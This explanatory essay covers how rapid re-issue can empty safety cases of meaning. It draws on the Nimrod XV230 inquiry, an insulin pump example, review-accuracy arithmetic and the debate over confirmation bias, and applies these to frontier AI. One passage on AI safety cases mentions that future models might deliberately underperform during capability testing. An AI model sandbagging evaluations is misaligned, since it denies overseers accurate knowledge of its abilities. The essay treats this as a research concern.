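# How rapid re-issue turns safety cases into compliance ritual

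## What is a safety case, and when has it become a ritual?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, aircraft, medical devices and weapons. In recent years, researchers, governments and some developers have taken an interest in using them for the most capable AI models.

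Safety cases grew out of a series of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names three: the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Until then, companies in these industries had mostly shown that a plant was safe by following set design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), those rules gave a company little reason to work out everything that might go wrong with its own plant. A safety case makes the company responsible for doing so.

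A safety case describes a system as it stands, and systems change. "Re-issue" means producing and approving a new version of the case, either when a new version of the system comes out or on a date fixed in advance. For some AI developers, the release interval, which is the time between one release and the next, is now a matter of weeks. If every release needs a new case at that pace, the work may turn into form-filling, where people complete and approve the document but nobody finds a hazard or changes a decision because of it.

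### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) quotes an industry standard that requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety. A document can meet one of these requirements and fail another, for example by persuading a board when it is wrong, or by being right but so long that nobody follows it.

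The claim is a statement about the system, for instance that it will not overheat in normal use. The evidence supports the claim and can include test results, calculations and field records. The argument explains why that evidence is enough for that claim. Buhl and colleagues insist that the top claim must be about an outcome. A claim that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests describes what the developer did, and it can be true even if the system is dangerous.

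Hawkins works through a small safety case for an infusion pump, a device that gives a patient controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins first defines the terms: a design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The hazard log, a running list of ways the pump could hurt someone, has three entries: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the patient gets an infection from the pump. The argument splits the top claim into three smaller claims, one for each hazard, and splits each of those again until a piece of evidence can settle it.

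To finish one branch, suppose (this part is not from Hawkins) that the evidence on low blood sugar is a bench test in which the pump's software blocked every attempted overdose. A hospital might report that the pump did overdose a patient, which counts directly against the claim. Hawkins would call this a rebuttal. Or an engineer might notice that the test used last year's software, in which case the claim could still be true, but the test no longer supports it. Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge. Both are defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. When a case goes through many versions, undercutting challenges need the most attention, because old evidence looks the same in a new document as it did in the old one.

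Another weakness of the pump's case is that its argument covers only the hazards in the log. If the pump can hurt people in a fourth way that nobody has listed, the top claim can be false even if all three branches hold.

### The document, and the people who accept it

The case is also more than the document people circulate. The full argument and evidence can be very large, so teams commonly summarise the current state of the case in a separate report that points readers to the rest. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, describes this practice. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for arguments about security or reliability as well as safety.) The distinction matters for re-issue because a team can update the report in an afternoon without revising the underlying argument or evidence.

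In the usual process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator accepts or rejects it. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision.

In principle, everyone involved treats the system as unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. Hawkins sets out the complaints of critics who think that safety case writers instead start from the belief that the system is safe and look for support. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of a conclusion already held. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on building and assessing safety cases, competent outside reviewers are a good defence against this bias, but they typically come in only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then the system has been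 built and may well have a launch date.

### Three ways to re-issue a case

Say the maker of the insulin pump changes the dosing software. What happens to the safety case?

The safety team could rewrite the safety case from scratch, listing the hazards again, rebuilding the argument and gathering evidence from the new version. This is slow and throws out good work along with bad, but it gives the team its best chance of finding the unlisted fourth hazard.

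Or they could amend the last version. Someone opens the old document, changes the passages that deal with the software and adds the new test results. Most of the rest is carried-forward text, copied from the previous version with little or no change. If the software has no bearing on infection, copying the infection branch is the right thing to do. The risk is that somebody has to decide what the change affects before doing the analysis that would test that decision.

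The remaining option is to maintain one continuing case. The team keeps the claims, evidence and hazard log under version control and updates them whenever the system changes or they learn something new about it. They seek acceptance again only after a material change, meaning one large enough to require a revised case and a new acceptance. SCSC's working group recommends something close to this. It wants the case to be part of managing the system, kept up to date from first concept to retirement, and warns against treating it purely as a deliverable that satisfies an obligation.

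For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible trigger for a new case. Their example includes a safety margin that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus further training using up to 10% of the computing power spent on the original pre-training. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Under such a rule, the number of releases would no longer determine the number of cases, since five small updates might share one and a single large update might need its own.

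### System cards and risk reports

AI developers seldom publish anything they call a safety case. The nearest equivalents are system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risk from all its models together.

Compared with what the definition requires, a system card tends to contain plenty of evidence but little argument. Buhl and colleagues say that neither a collection of information relevant to a decision nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because something still has to explain why the information is enough. Forty test results, for example, would not be a safety case without an explanation of how they add up to acceptable safety. Cards often do contain part of an argument, namely that the model falls below some danger threshold in the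 developer's safety framework (its general policy for managing severe risks). A full case would also have to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release in the way the developer plans.

A risk report is closer in form to a safety case, since its writers reach a conclusion about risk and give reasons for it. But it covers many models and uses at once, which makes it harder to tell which claim a new release would undermine. Risk reports are also written on a schedule, so a model can come out between two of them. For both kinds of document, the company that writes it generally also decides whether to release the model.

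Nobody can close part of the gap at present. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the process should run at an AI company. A writer sends the case to a red team, which attacks it and either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. But the paper also says that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible. Nobody knows, for example, how to word the top claim, or whether future models might deliberately underperform when developers test their abilities. If developers must still produce a case for every release, on a short deadline, they may well produce something that only resembles one.

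### What an approval is worth

Compliance ritual is safety paperwork that people complete and approve in much the same way whether or not the system is safe. A good test is whether unsafe systems are nearly as likely to be approved as safe ones. If they are, approval gives almost no information about a system's safety. This test is better than looking for boilerplate, rows of signatures or bored reviewers, because a dull and repetitive document can still stop a bad release.

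Some made-up numbers help. Suppose 5% of releases have a serious flaw. A careful review stops 80% of the flawed releases and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. A weak review stops 15% of the flawed releases and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 releases, 100 are flawed and 1,900 are sound, and the results come out like this:

| | Careful review | Weak review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed releases approved | 20 | 85 | 100 |
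| Sound releases approved | 1,710 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Chance that an approved release is flawed | 1.2% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Chance that a stopped release is flawed | 30% | 14% | n/a |

So approval by the careful reviewers cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 1.2%. Approval by the weak ones cuts it to about 4.5%, which is hardly better than having no review. In general, if a share *p* of releases is flawed, and reviewers stop a share *d* of the flawed ones and a share *f* of the sound ones, then:

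chance of a flaw after approval = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

When *d* equals *f*, this reduces to *p*, and approval carries no information, however many releases the reviewers reject. For example, a panel that decided by coin toss would reject about half of all releases and look very strict, but its approvals would be worthless.

The approval rate is a bad guide to how good a review is. The careful reviewers pass 86.5% of releases and the weak ones 94.5%. An outsider who sees only a long run of approvals can't tell whether the review is weak or the developer rarely submits anything flawed. The outsider would need to know the share of flawed systems that are approved, which nobody knows on the day of the decision.

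The careful review holds up 190 sound releases to catch 80 flawed ones, and those delays matter to a company that ships often. The weak review still has some use, because a release it stops is nearly three times as likely as the average release to be flawed, but its approval adds almost no evidence that a release is sound.

The table also leaves out any benefit from writing the safety case. If engineers find and fix half of the serious flaws while building the case, only 2.5% of releases are flawed when they reach the reviewers, and about 2.2% are flawed after the weak review. A weak review is therefore a much smaller problem when the analysis is honest than when the text is copied. To show that a safety case has become a ritual, one has to examine how it was written as well as how it was approved.

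### Why empty safety work survives

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call it "probative blindness" when safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. ("Probative" is a legal term for evidence that tends to prove something.) They see it in accidents, with hindsight, and also in everyday safety work. In the example above, a manager has this problem if they hold an approval from the weak review and believe that the risk is 1.2%. Much of the danger comes from that belief. An approval that everyone knew was a formality would waste time and money, but nobody would release a system because of it.

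Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so organisations rely instead on proof that the safety activities took place. Rae and Provan don't condemn this, because an organisation that did no safety work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not get on with its business.

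In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) counted safety cases as safety work, along with risk assessments and injury statistics. They said organisations do this work to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Regulators contribute to this because inspectors cannot watch a road crew all day, so they examine paperwork for much of their regulation, and companies then produce paperwork for them. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. Field staff at another firm had told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide.

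Rae added that some safety work makes a big difference, but in Rae's view very little specific evidence shows which work does so, or when.

The accounting scholar Michael Power had made a broader argument of this kind in the 1990s. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* described an explosion of checking in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, with medical, environmental, quality and teaching audits joining the financial ones. Somebody has to document and standardise a task before anyone can audit it. Organisations therefore arrange their work and records to suit the auditor, who may confirm that the records are in order but learn little about the work.

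Power has since been fairly critical of the thesis. In *The audit society* (2000), an essay reconsidering it, Power granted that many of the claims needed further empirical support. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power replies to three criticisms of the book: that it was too centred on the UK, that it lacked a theory of the mechanism that keeps the effects going, and that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking examples because they already show the result to be explained.

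Safety cases usually face an official inquiry only after an accident, so the well-known examples are biased towards failures. The most notorious empty safety case was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry that called it essentially a "paperwork" exercise was held because a Nimrod had been lost over Afghanistan in 2006. However, Buhl and colleagues note that few empirical studies show safety cases to be effective, although practitioners mostly believe that they are.

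### The argument in four steps

A check can become a ritual whatever the pace of work, if people perform it for outsiders or arrange their work to suit the auditor. The argument about rapid re-issue adds a more specific cause, the schedule. The fourth step of that argument is mostly arithmetic, but the first three are claims about how people behave, which could hold at some companies and not others.

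1. **Frequent re-issue shortens the work.** If the release interval falls from a year to a month and every release needs a case, the same team has a twelfth of the time for each one. This does no harm if most releases change very little, because honest work on a small change is also short.

2. **Writers reuse text.** With less time, they open the last version and alter what they must. The copied parts are fine where the system has stayed the same. Where it has changed, the case now rests on evidence about a system that no longer exists, like the bench test on last year's pump software.

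3. **Reviewers look less hard.** They have more documents to read, each looks much like the one before, and the one before was probably all right. The term for this is reviewer fatigue: a fall in the care or success with which reviewers look for faults, caused by workload or repetition. Repetition might also help, since a reviewer who knows the system well could be quicker to see what is new.

4. **The approval stops meaning anything.** As reviewers catch fewer flawed releases, *d* slides towards *f* and the risk after approval climbs back towards the 5% it started from. How far it climbs depends on how far the reviewers slip. If they still stopped half of the flawed releases and 8% of the sound ones, the risk after approval would be about 2.8%, more than double the careful reviewers' figure and still well short of the 4.5% that makes a review hardly worth holding.

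## What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case?

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister known for aviation work, led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of one of these aircraft and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry's brief also covered how people compile safety cases in general, both civilian and military.

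### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Enemy fire was not involved. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that the crew could not have put the fire out because it started low in the aircraft, in a place they could not reach and that had no automatic fire protection.

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigators' work short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Using photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment, a military Board of Inquiry concluded within seven months that fuel had probably collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay and met a duct carrying very hot air. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct but was less certain where the fuel came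 from. Most likely, a tank had overflowed while XV230 was refuelling in flight. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

If the fuel came from the overflow, quite possibly nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance for people who write safety cases for British military aircraft, stresses this point. The valve that released the fuel and the duct were both working as designed. The valve sat just in front of the compartment, so fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. A search for broken parts would not have found this hazard. To find it, someone had to look at the whole design and ask what happens when this valve releases fuel in front of that duct, which is the sort of question a safety case is supposed to make people ask.

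### Four years, three organisations

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) began to require safety cases for military aircraft under regulations introduced in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's had already started. The case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Nimrod Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

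BAE's engineers left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. BAE had therefore recorded part of this danger but failed to assess it properly. For many of the open hazards, its engineers offered only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much of it was still open.

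The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and it signed off BAE's work. It then classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ's job was to catch this kind of mistake, but it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

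A reviewer who signs a safety case without reading it will approve a flawed one as readily as a sound one, so the signature does not change the risk. On Nimrod the signature was worse than useless because people believed it. Representatives of the project team and QinetiQ left the handover with what Haddon-Cave called "a false sense of security", which is the probative blindness that Rae and Alexander describe.

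The Review singled out three people at BAE, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ for significant criticism. BAE seems to have resisted the findings during the inquiry. A press report archived by News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout.

Haddon-Cave's main conclusion was that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This judgement is counterfactual, and he made it knowing where the fire had started, but there were clues at the time. H73 was on the list. Crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during in-flight refuelling and re-enter the fuselage. In November 2004, about four months before the case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which he thought should have been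 a "wake up call".

### Errors that a mechanic could have corrected

The missed hazard was only part of the trouble. The Military Aviation Authority picks out several statements in the safety case that were false:

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
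| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Finding these errors did not require advanced analysis. A member of the aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and a mechanic could have corrected the one about leaks. But the people who flew Nimrods from RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed. To see all of it, they would have had to use one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

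In the authority's view, the error about fire protection did extra harm because readers who believe a system will put out a fire have less reason to think hard about how one might start. Such an error could also survive any number of later versions unless somebody inspects the aircraft.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave blamed a "general malaise" for the poor work of three competent organisations. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore meant recording what they thought they already knew, and the job turned into paperwork and box-ticking. An open hazard looked like an unfinished form, which people naturally wanted to complete.

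Thirty years of service is real evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it sounded because the manufacturer had changed the aircraft during that time. It added a further hot-air system in about 1979 and a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave counted both changes, along with the original duct, among the design flaws that led to the loss. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had been flying with all three for only about 12 years. Much of the service record therefore came from earlier versions of the aircraft, just as the insulin pump's bench test came from old software.

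The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod losses, including one in which the crew had to ditch in the sea because of a fire they couldn't put out. People had also grown used to fuel leaks, because each leak that did not start a fire made the next one seem less important. In a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and called this "the normalization of deviance".

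Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. In his view, the military safety case system had strayed from its purpose and created a culture of "paper safety", in which organisations produce safety documents at the expense of real safety. These were typically thick, glossy documents written by consultants, and they reassured people about equipment that was plainly unsafe.

### Cuts and reorganisation

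Besides complacency, cuts and reorganisation in the MOD while the safety case was being prepared also contributed. The Review covers them in its thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry faced a 3% budget cut over three years and an assumed efficiency saving of 3% a year. Its logistics organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its output costs by 20% by 2005/06. One reorganisation followed another. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, and full airworthiness audits lapsed. A former senior officer told the inquiry that to get ahead you once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 you had to be on top of your budget.

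In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet had warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Demands then grew further because of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq and delays to the replacement aircraft, which kept the old ones in service longer than planned.

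All of this affected the project team that was supposed to check BAE's work. People described its leader's job as "awesome", and he told the inquiry he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave concluded that the leader and a colleague had given the safety case materially less attention than it needed because they were busy delivering savings and reorganisation. He thought the pressure partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

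This part of the story comes closest to the first step of the argument about rapid re-issue, in which people run short of time. However, budgets, wars and restructuring took up the time, not other safety cases. Lack of time also explains the ministry's failures much better than the contractors'. Cuts at the MOD may be why a distracted officer didn't read a report closely, but they don't explain why BAE hid the number of open hazards, or why an advisory firm signed off reports that none of its staff had read.

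### The faults Haddon-Cave found elsewhere

In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults that he considered common in military safety cases. In shortened form, they are:

1. The documents are long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify an invoice or to give the report a "thud factor".
2. The language is obscure.
3. Trivial hazards receive as much attention as catastrophic ones.
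4. For an old aircraft, the work amounts to archaeology among design papers from decades ago.
5. Project teams hand the job to outside consultants, who may never have seen the aircraft.
6. The people who operate and maintain the aircraft contribute little or nothing.
7. The cost is out of proportion to the risk or modification at issue.
8. The writers treat an old aircraft as if it were still in its original condition.
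9. The writers aim only at compliance, follow the same mechanical format and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
10. Auditors look at the process and not at the substance.
11. The writers argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
12. The finished case sits on a shelf, and nobody uses it to keep track of hazards.

Consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

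The list supports arguments both for and against frequent re-issue. The ninth fault, the mechanical format, would probably get worse if the same people had to write a new case every month. The twelfth, that nobody opens the case after approval, is a reason to revise it more often, since a rule requiring a fresh look at every change would at least make people reopen it. Anyone who cites Nimrod against frequent safety cases has to address the twelfth fault.

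Haddon-Cave drew on earlier criticism of safety cases by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly's article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", had appeared in the SCSC's newsletter in January 2008. Haddon-Cave thought it should be compulsory reading for many of the people who sold safety cases.

Kelly described seven traps. The first is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is fixed, when they can only make excuses for it. The second, which Kelly called the biggest, is to treat the document as the goal. Others include smoothing over awkward facts, for instance by claiming to have dealt with every hazard when the log cited as evidence shows a messier picture. Organisations can also leave the case unused once it is written, or fill it with large coloured diagrams that make everyone more confident than they should be. Some have people who can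 write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge one.

The remaining trap matters most here. Kelly called it the "prescriptive" safety case, meaning one that has become routine. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, this can happen when writers go through a standard clause by clause, when they pile up detail without an argument, or "through re-use and over-familiarity". If every case from one field starts to look the same, the authority advises organisations to worry that people have stopped thinking, and reviewers to ask whether the writers have forced new issues into an old structure. This warning, which was in print before the Review came out, is very nearly the second step of the argument about re-issue, in which writers reuse text. But it is only an experienced observer's warning. The authority's summary gives no example of a safety case that went wrong in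 this way, and the Nimrod's was not one.

### From the Review into official guidance

Both lists became part of official guidance. The Military Aviation Authority devotes a chapter of its manual to them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation covers them in an appendix to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors. It kept the appendix when it replaced that guide with *Safety cases* in June 2026. Both nuclear guides cover Kelly's routine safety case in only one sentence, without the remark about re-use.

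The military and nuclear guides reproduce Haddon-Cave's list, and Haddon-Cave endorsed Kelly's, so these documents should not be counted as separate confirmations. Another appendix in the 2022 guide is more useful evidence, because there the Office for Nuclear Regulation describes problems that its own inspectors had met. Several closely match those in the Nimrod safety case. Some cases did not describe the plant as it was, because the writers didn't know it well or hadn't asked the operators. Some reflected a "good news culture", in which writers played down difficulties or put them off to a future plan with no firm date. In some, writers had used "cut and paste" to copy so much detail into the main document that readers could no longer find the argument.

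The regulator also observed that time pressure could lead a company to choose the wrong scope and produce a technically correct case for the wrong question. It found that when a large case consisted of many documents, people sometimes assumed the whole was sound once somebody had signed each part. These observations show that the faults exist outside the military, but the regulator did not report how often it met them.

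These problems evidently haven't gone away. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the new guide and said one aim was to return safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents that companies use to operate safely, rather than ones "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". That was 17 years after the Nimrod Review, in an industry with far more experience of safety cases than the RAF had in 2001.

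### How far the example reaches

The Nimrod case is not an example of rapid re-issue. It was the aircraft's first safety case, so its authors had no previous version to copy, and QinetiQ's reviewers had not been worn down by a series of near-identical ones. The authors also had nearly four years, and the design was decades old. If anything, inexperience explains the failure better than repetition does. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the risk consultancy Risktec, notes that the military system dated only from 2002, but adds that industries with a longer history of safety cases had also struggled.

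The Nimrod safety case ended in the kind of meaningless approval that the argument about rapid re-issue predicts, but rapid re-issue was not the cause. This weakens the argument a little. The Nimrod case was slow, well funded and produced only once, and it was still empty. A longer release interval therefore doesn't guarantee a good safety case, and when a case produced on a fast schedule is empty, the schedule may not be the reason.

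Several of the causes could easily recur on a fast schedule, though, and the most important is the presumption of safety. A company that updates its insulin pump every month soon has a run of releases that hurt nobody, and its engineers will be tempted to treat the next safety case as a record of what they already know. They would be worse off than the Nimrod team in one respect, because each version of the pump has only a few weeks of use behind it.

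Nimrod's outsourcing problem also applies to safety cases that are re-issued rapidly. BAE's engineers had the design papers but not the crews' knowledge of how the aircraft flew, and the MOD, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, "outsourced its thinking". A team with a case due every few weeks has a motive to pass the writing to someone else, or to software. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now expects companies to be open about where they have used artificial intelligence to draft a safety case or build its argument, and to check that the result is fit for purpose.

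BAE rushed its work and cut corners even though the project lasted nearly four years, so a generous timetable did not by itself produce careful work. The number of hours competent people spend on the hazards before somebody has to sign is what matters. A short release interval limits those hours, and a long one helps only if managers use the extra time for that work.

The sign-offs may be the part of the Nimrod failure most relevant to rapid re-issue. The customer and an independent adviser both signed the safety case, but one had not read the reports carefully and the other had not read them at all. This can happen without a monthly deadline, but on a monthly schedule checkers would also have earlier months' signatures to rely on.

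## How does rewriting a safety case from its last version affect what it says?

Anyone who re-issues a safety case works from the last version, which somebody has already approved. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had no such version. Writers working from an approved version might drift towards its conclusion, a danger that safety engineers have argued about since at least 2011. They might also copy its text without checking it. Researchers have measured this kind of copying in hospitals and company reports, but hardly at all in safety cases.

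### Starting from the conclusion

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argued that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, and some evidence to support it, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, even honest engineers who have to prove safety will concentrate on the signs of safety. Leveson concluded that certifiers should not base their decisions on arguments for safety at all.

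Leveson would rather ask engineers how a system could do harm. In one assessment of a missile defence system, analysts using her method looked for ways a missile might launch by accident, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component was doing exactly what its designers intended, like the valve and the duct on the Nimrod. The result is striking, though it comes from the method's inventor. The slides also go too far on the Nimrod. They say the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

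Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, had a similar worry. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep confirmation bias out of a safety case. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation engineers use to draw an argument affects its structure. Diagrams in the usual notation, Goal Structuring Notation, run from the top claim down to the evidence, so the engineer begins by writing that the system is safe. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) cited the earlier work only as "some evidence" that the notation leads to confirmation bias.

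Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, thought the whole charge would prove baseless on inspection. Ladkin (2014) gave six reasons in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. People mean different things by "safety case", and the bias is hard to define. Assessors read the same arguments and evidence whether or not the rules call them a safety case, and some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of rules. He had taught logic for decades without seeing the bias impair trained students, and had not seen it in professional assessors either. He also cited a study as having established that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to spot logical fallacies.

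Most of this is about people who assess a finished argument, but Leveson's complaint is mainly about the people who write it. Even an assessor with flawless logic can't object to a test that the writer never thought to run.

Ladkin's sixth reason describes a bias he thought was real, though he doubted the rest of Leveson's argument. An international standard, IEC 61508, lets a company put old software to a new use if the software is "proven in use" and the new setting is sufficiently close to the old one. According to Ladkin, most people don't know how close is close enough, and assessors come under pressure to accept equipment on weaker evidence than they should. The insulin pump's old bench test raises the same problem.

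They also disagreed over the definition. Ladkin wanted to reserve the term for someone who believes a thing, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true and believes it more for that reason alone. Leveson answered that psychologists don't define it that way. She seems to be right, but Ladkin's version fits re-issue rather well, since a pump maker's confidence grows with every release that hurts nobody. Ladkin also granted that readers sometimes accept a case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it. He called this "a bias worthy of a name" but didn't think the term covered it.

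White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, gave the thread's one good counterexample, a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, and White set out to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence showed instead that removing or disabling it would reduce the overall risk. So a writer who expects a system to be safe can still conclude the opposite. But White doesn't mention an earlier approved version, and calling a device unsafe takes more courage when your own company signed a document last month saying it was safe.

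### The missing evidence on safety cases in general

Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory of safety cases. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), they dismissed some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but called confirmation bias a credible risk. Their larger complaint was that almost nobody had tested whether safety cases work. The main review of the question relied on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews with people about their own practice. Accounts of successful big projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

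They did not conclude that safety cases are useless. Most safety activities have the same problem, since accidents are rare, companies keep their documents private and no manager will pay for the same job twice to compare methods. They thought no effect was the least likely result, because a safety case at least takes money that could have gone to other safety work.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules and led the design of Australia's offshore regulator, was more positive about safety cases. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepted the point about confirmation bias and answered that this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each case. His answer leaves the reviewers to deal with the bias. He also objected that Leveson gave no source for saying that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher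 accident rates.

Wilkinson quoted a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra to show the benefits. It found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Sometimes, writing the safety case was the first time an organisation had thought about its operations in such a structured way. If much of the benefit comes from that first careful look, a company that copies the result every month gets little further benefit. This is an inference, because Vectra's finding is about the rules as a whole, not the difference between first and later cases.

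### What the old version adds

When a team writes its first safety case, "the pump is safe" is a candidate hypothesis. By the next version it is an approved finding, and anyone who wants to overturn it has to explain why the company released the previous pump. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (2018), which summarises general psychology for people who build such models, makes a similar distinction. People testing a candidate hypothesis tend to look for examples that fit it, whereas confirmation bias in the strict sense concerns hypotheses they already regard as established.

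The same review reports that delaying judgement and slowing down the work reduced confirmation bias in several studies. When researchers told people to search for evidence both for and against a hypothesis, 27.5% showed a closely related bias, compared with 50% of a control group. None of this research was about safety engineers, but if it applies to them, a schedule that makes them hurry should make the bias worse.

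Old text might also act as an anchor, a starting point that people fail to move far enough away from. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Last month's risk estimate is much better informed than a number from a wheel, so staying close to it is often sensible. It is only a guess that an old paragraph affects a new one in the same way.

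A writer who revises the last version of a safety case can miss a change's unexpected effects. Suppose an insulin pump gets new dosing software, and the writer updates the passages on dosing. The new software also uses more power, so the battery now runs out during the night, the pump stops and the patient's blood sugar rises. The claim about battery life is in a part of the case that the writer had no reason to open, so it stays the same in the new version. A writer starting from scratch would at least have had to ask how long the battery lasts.

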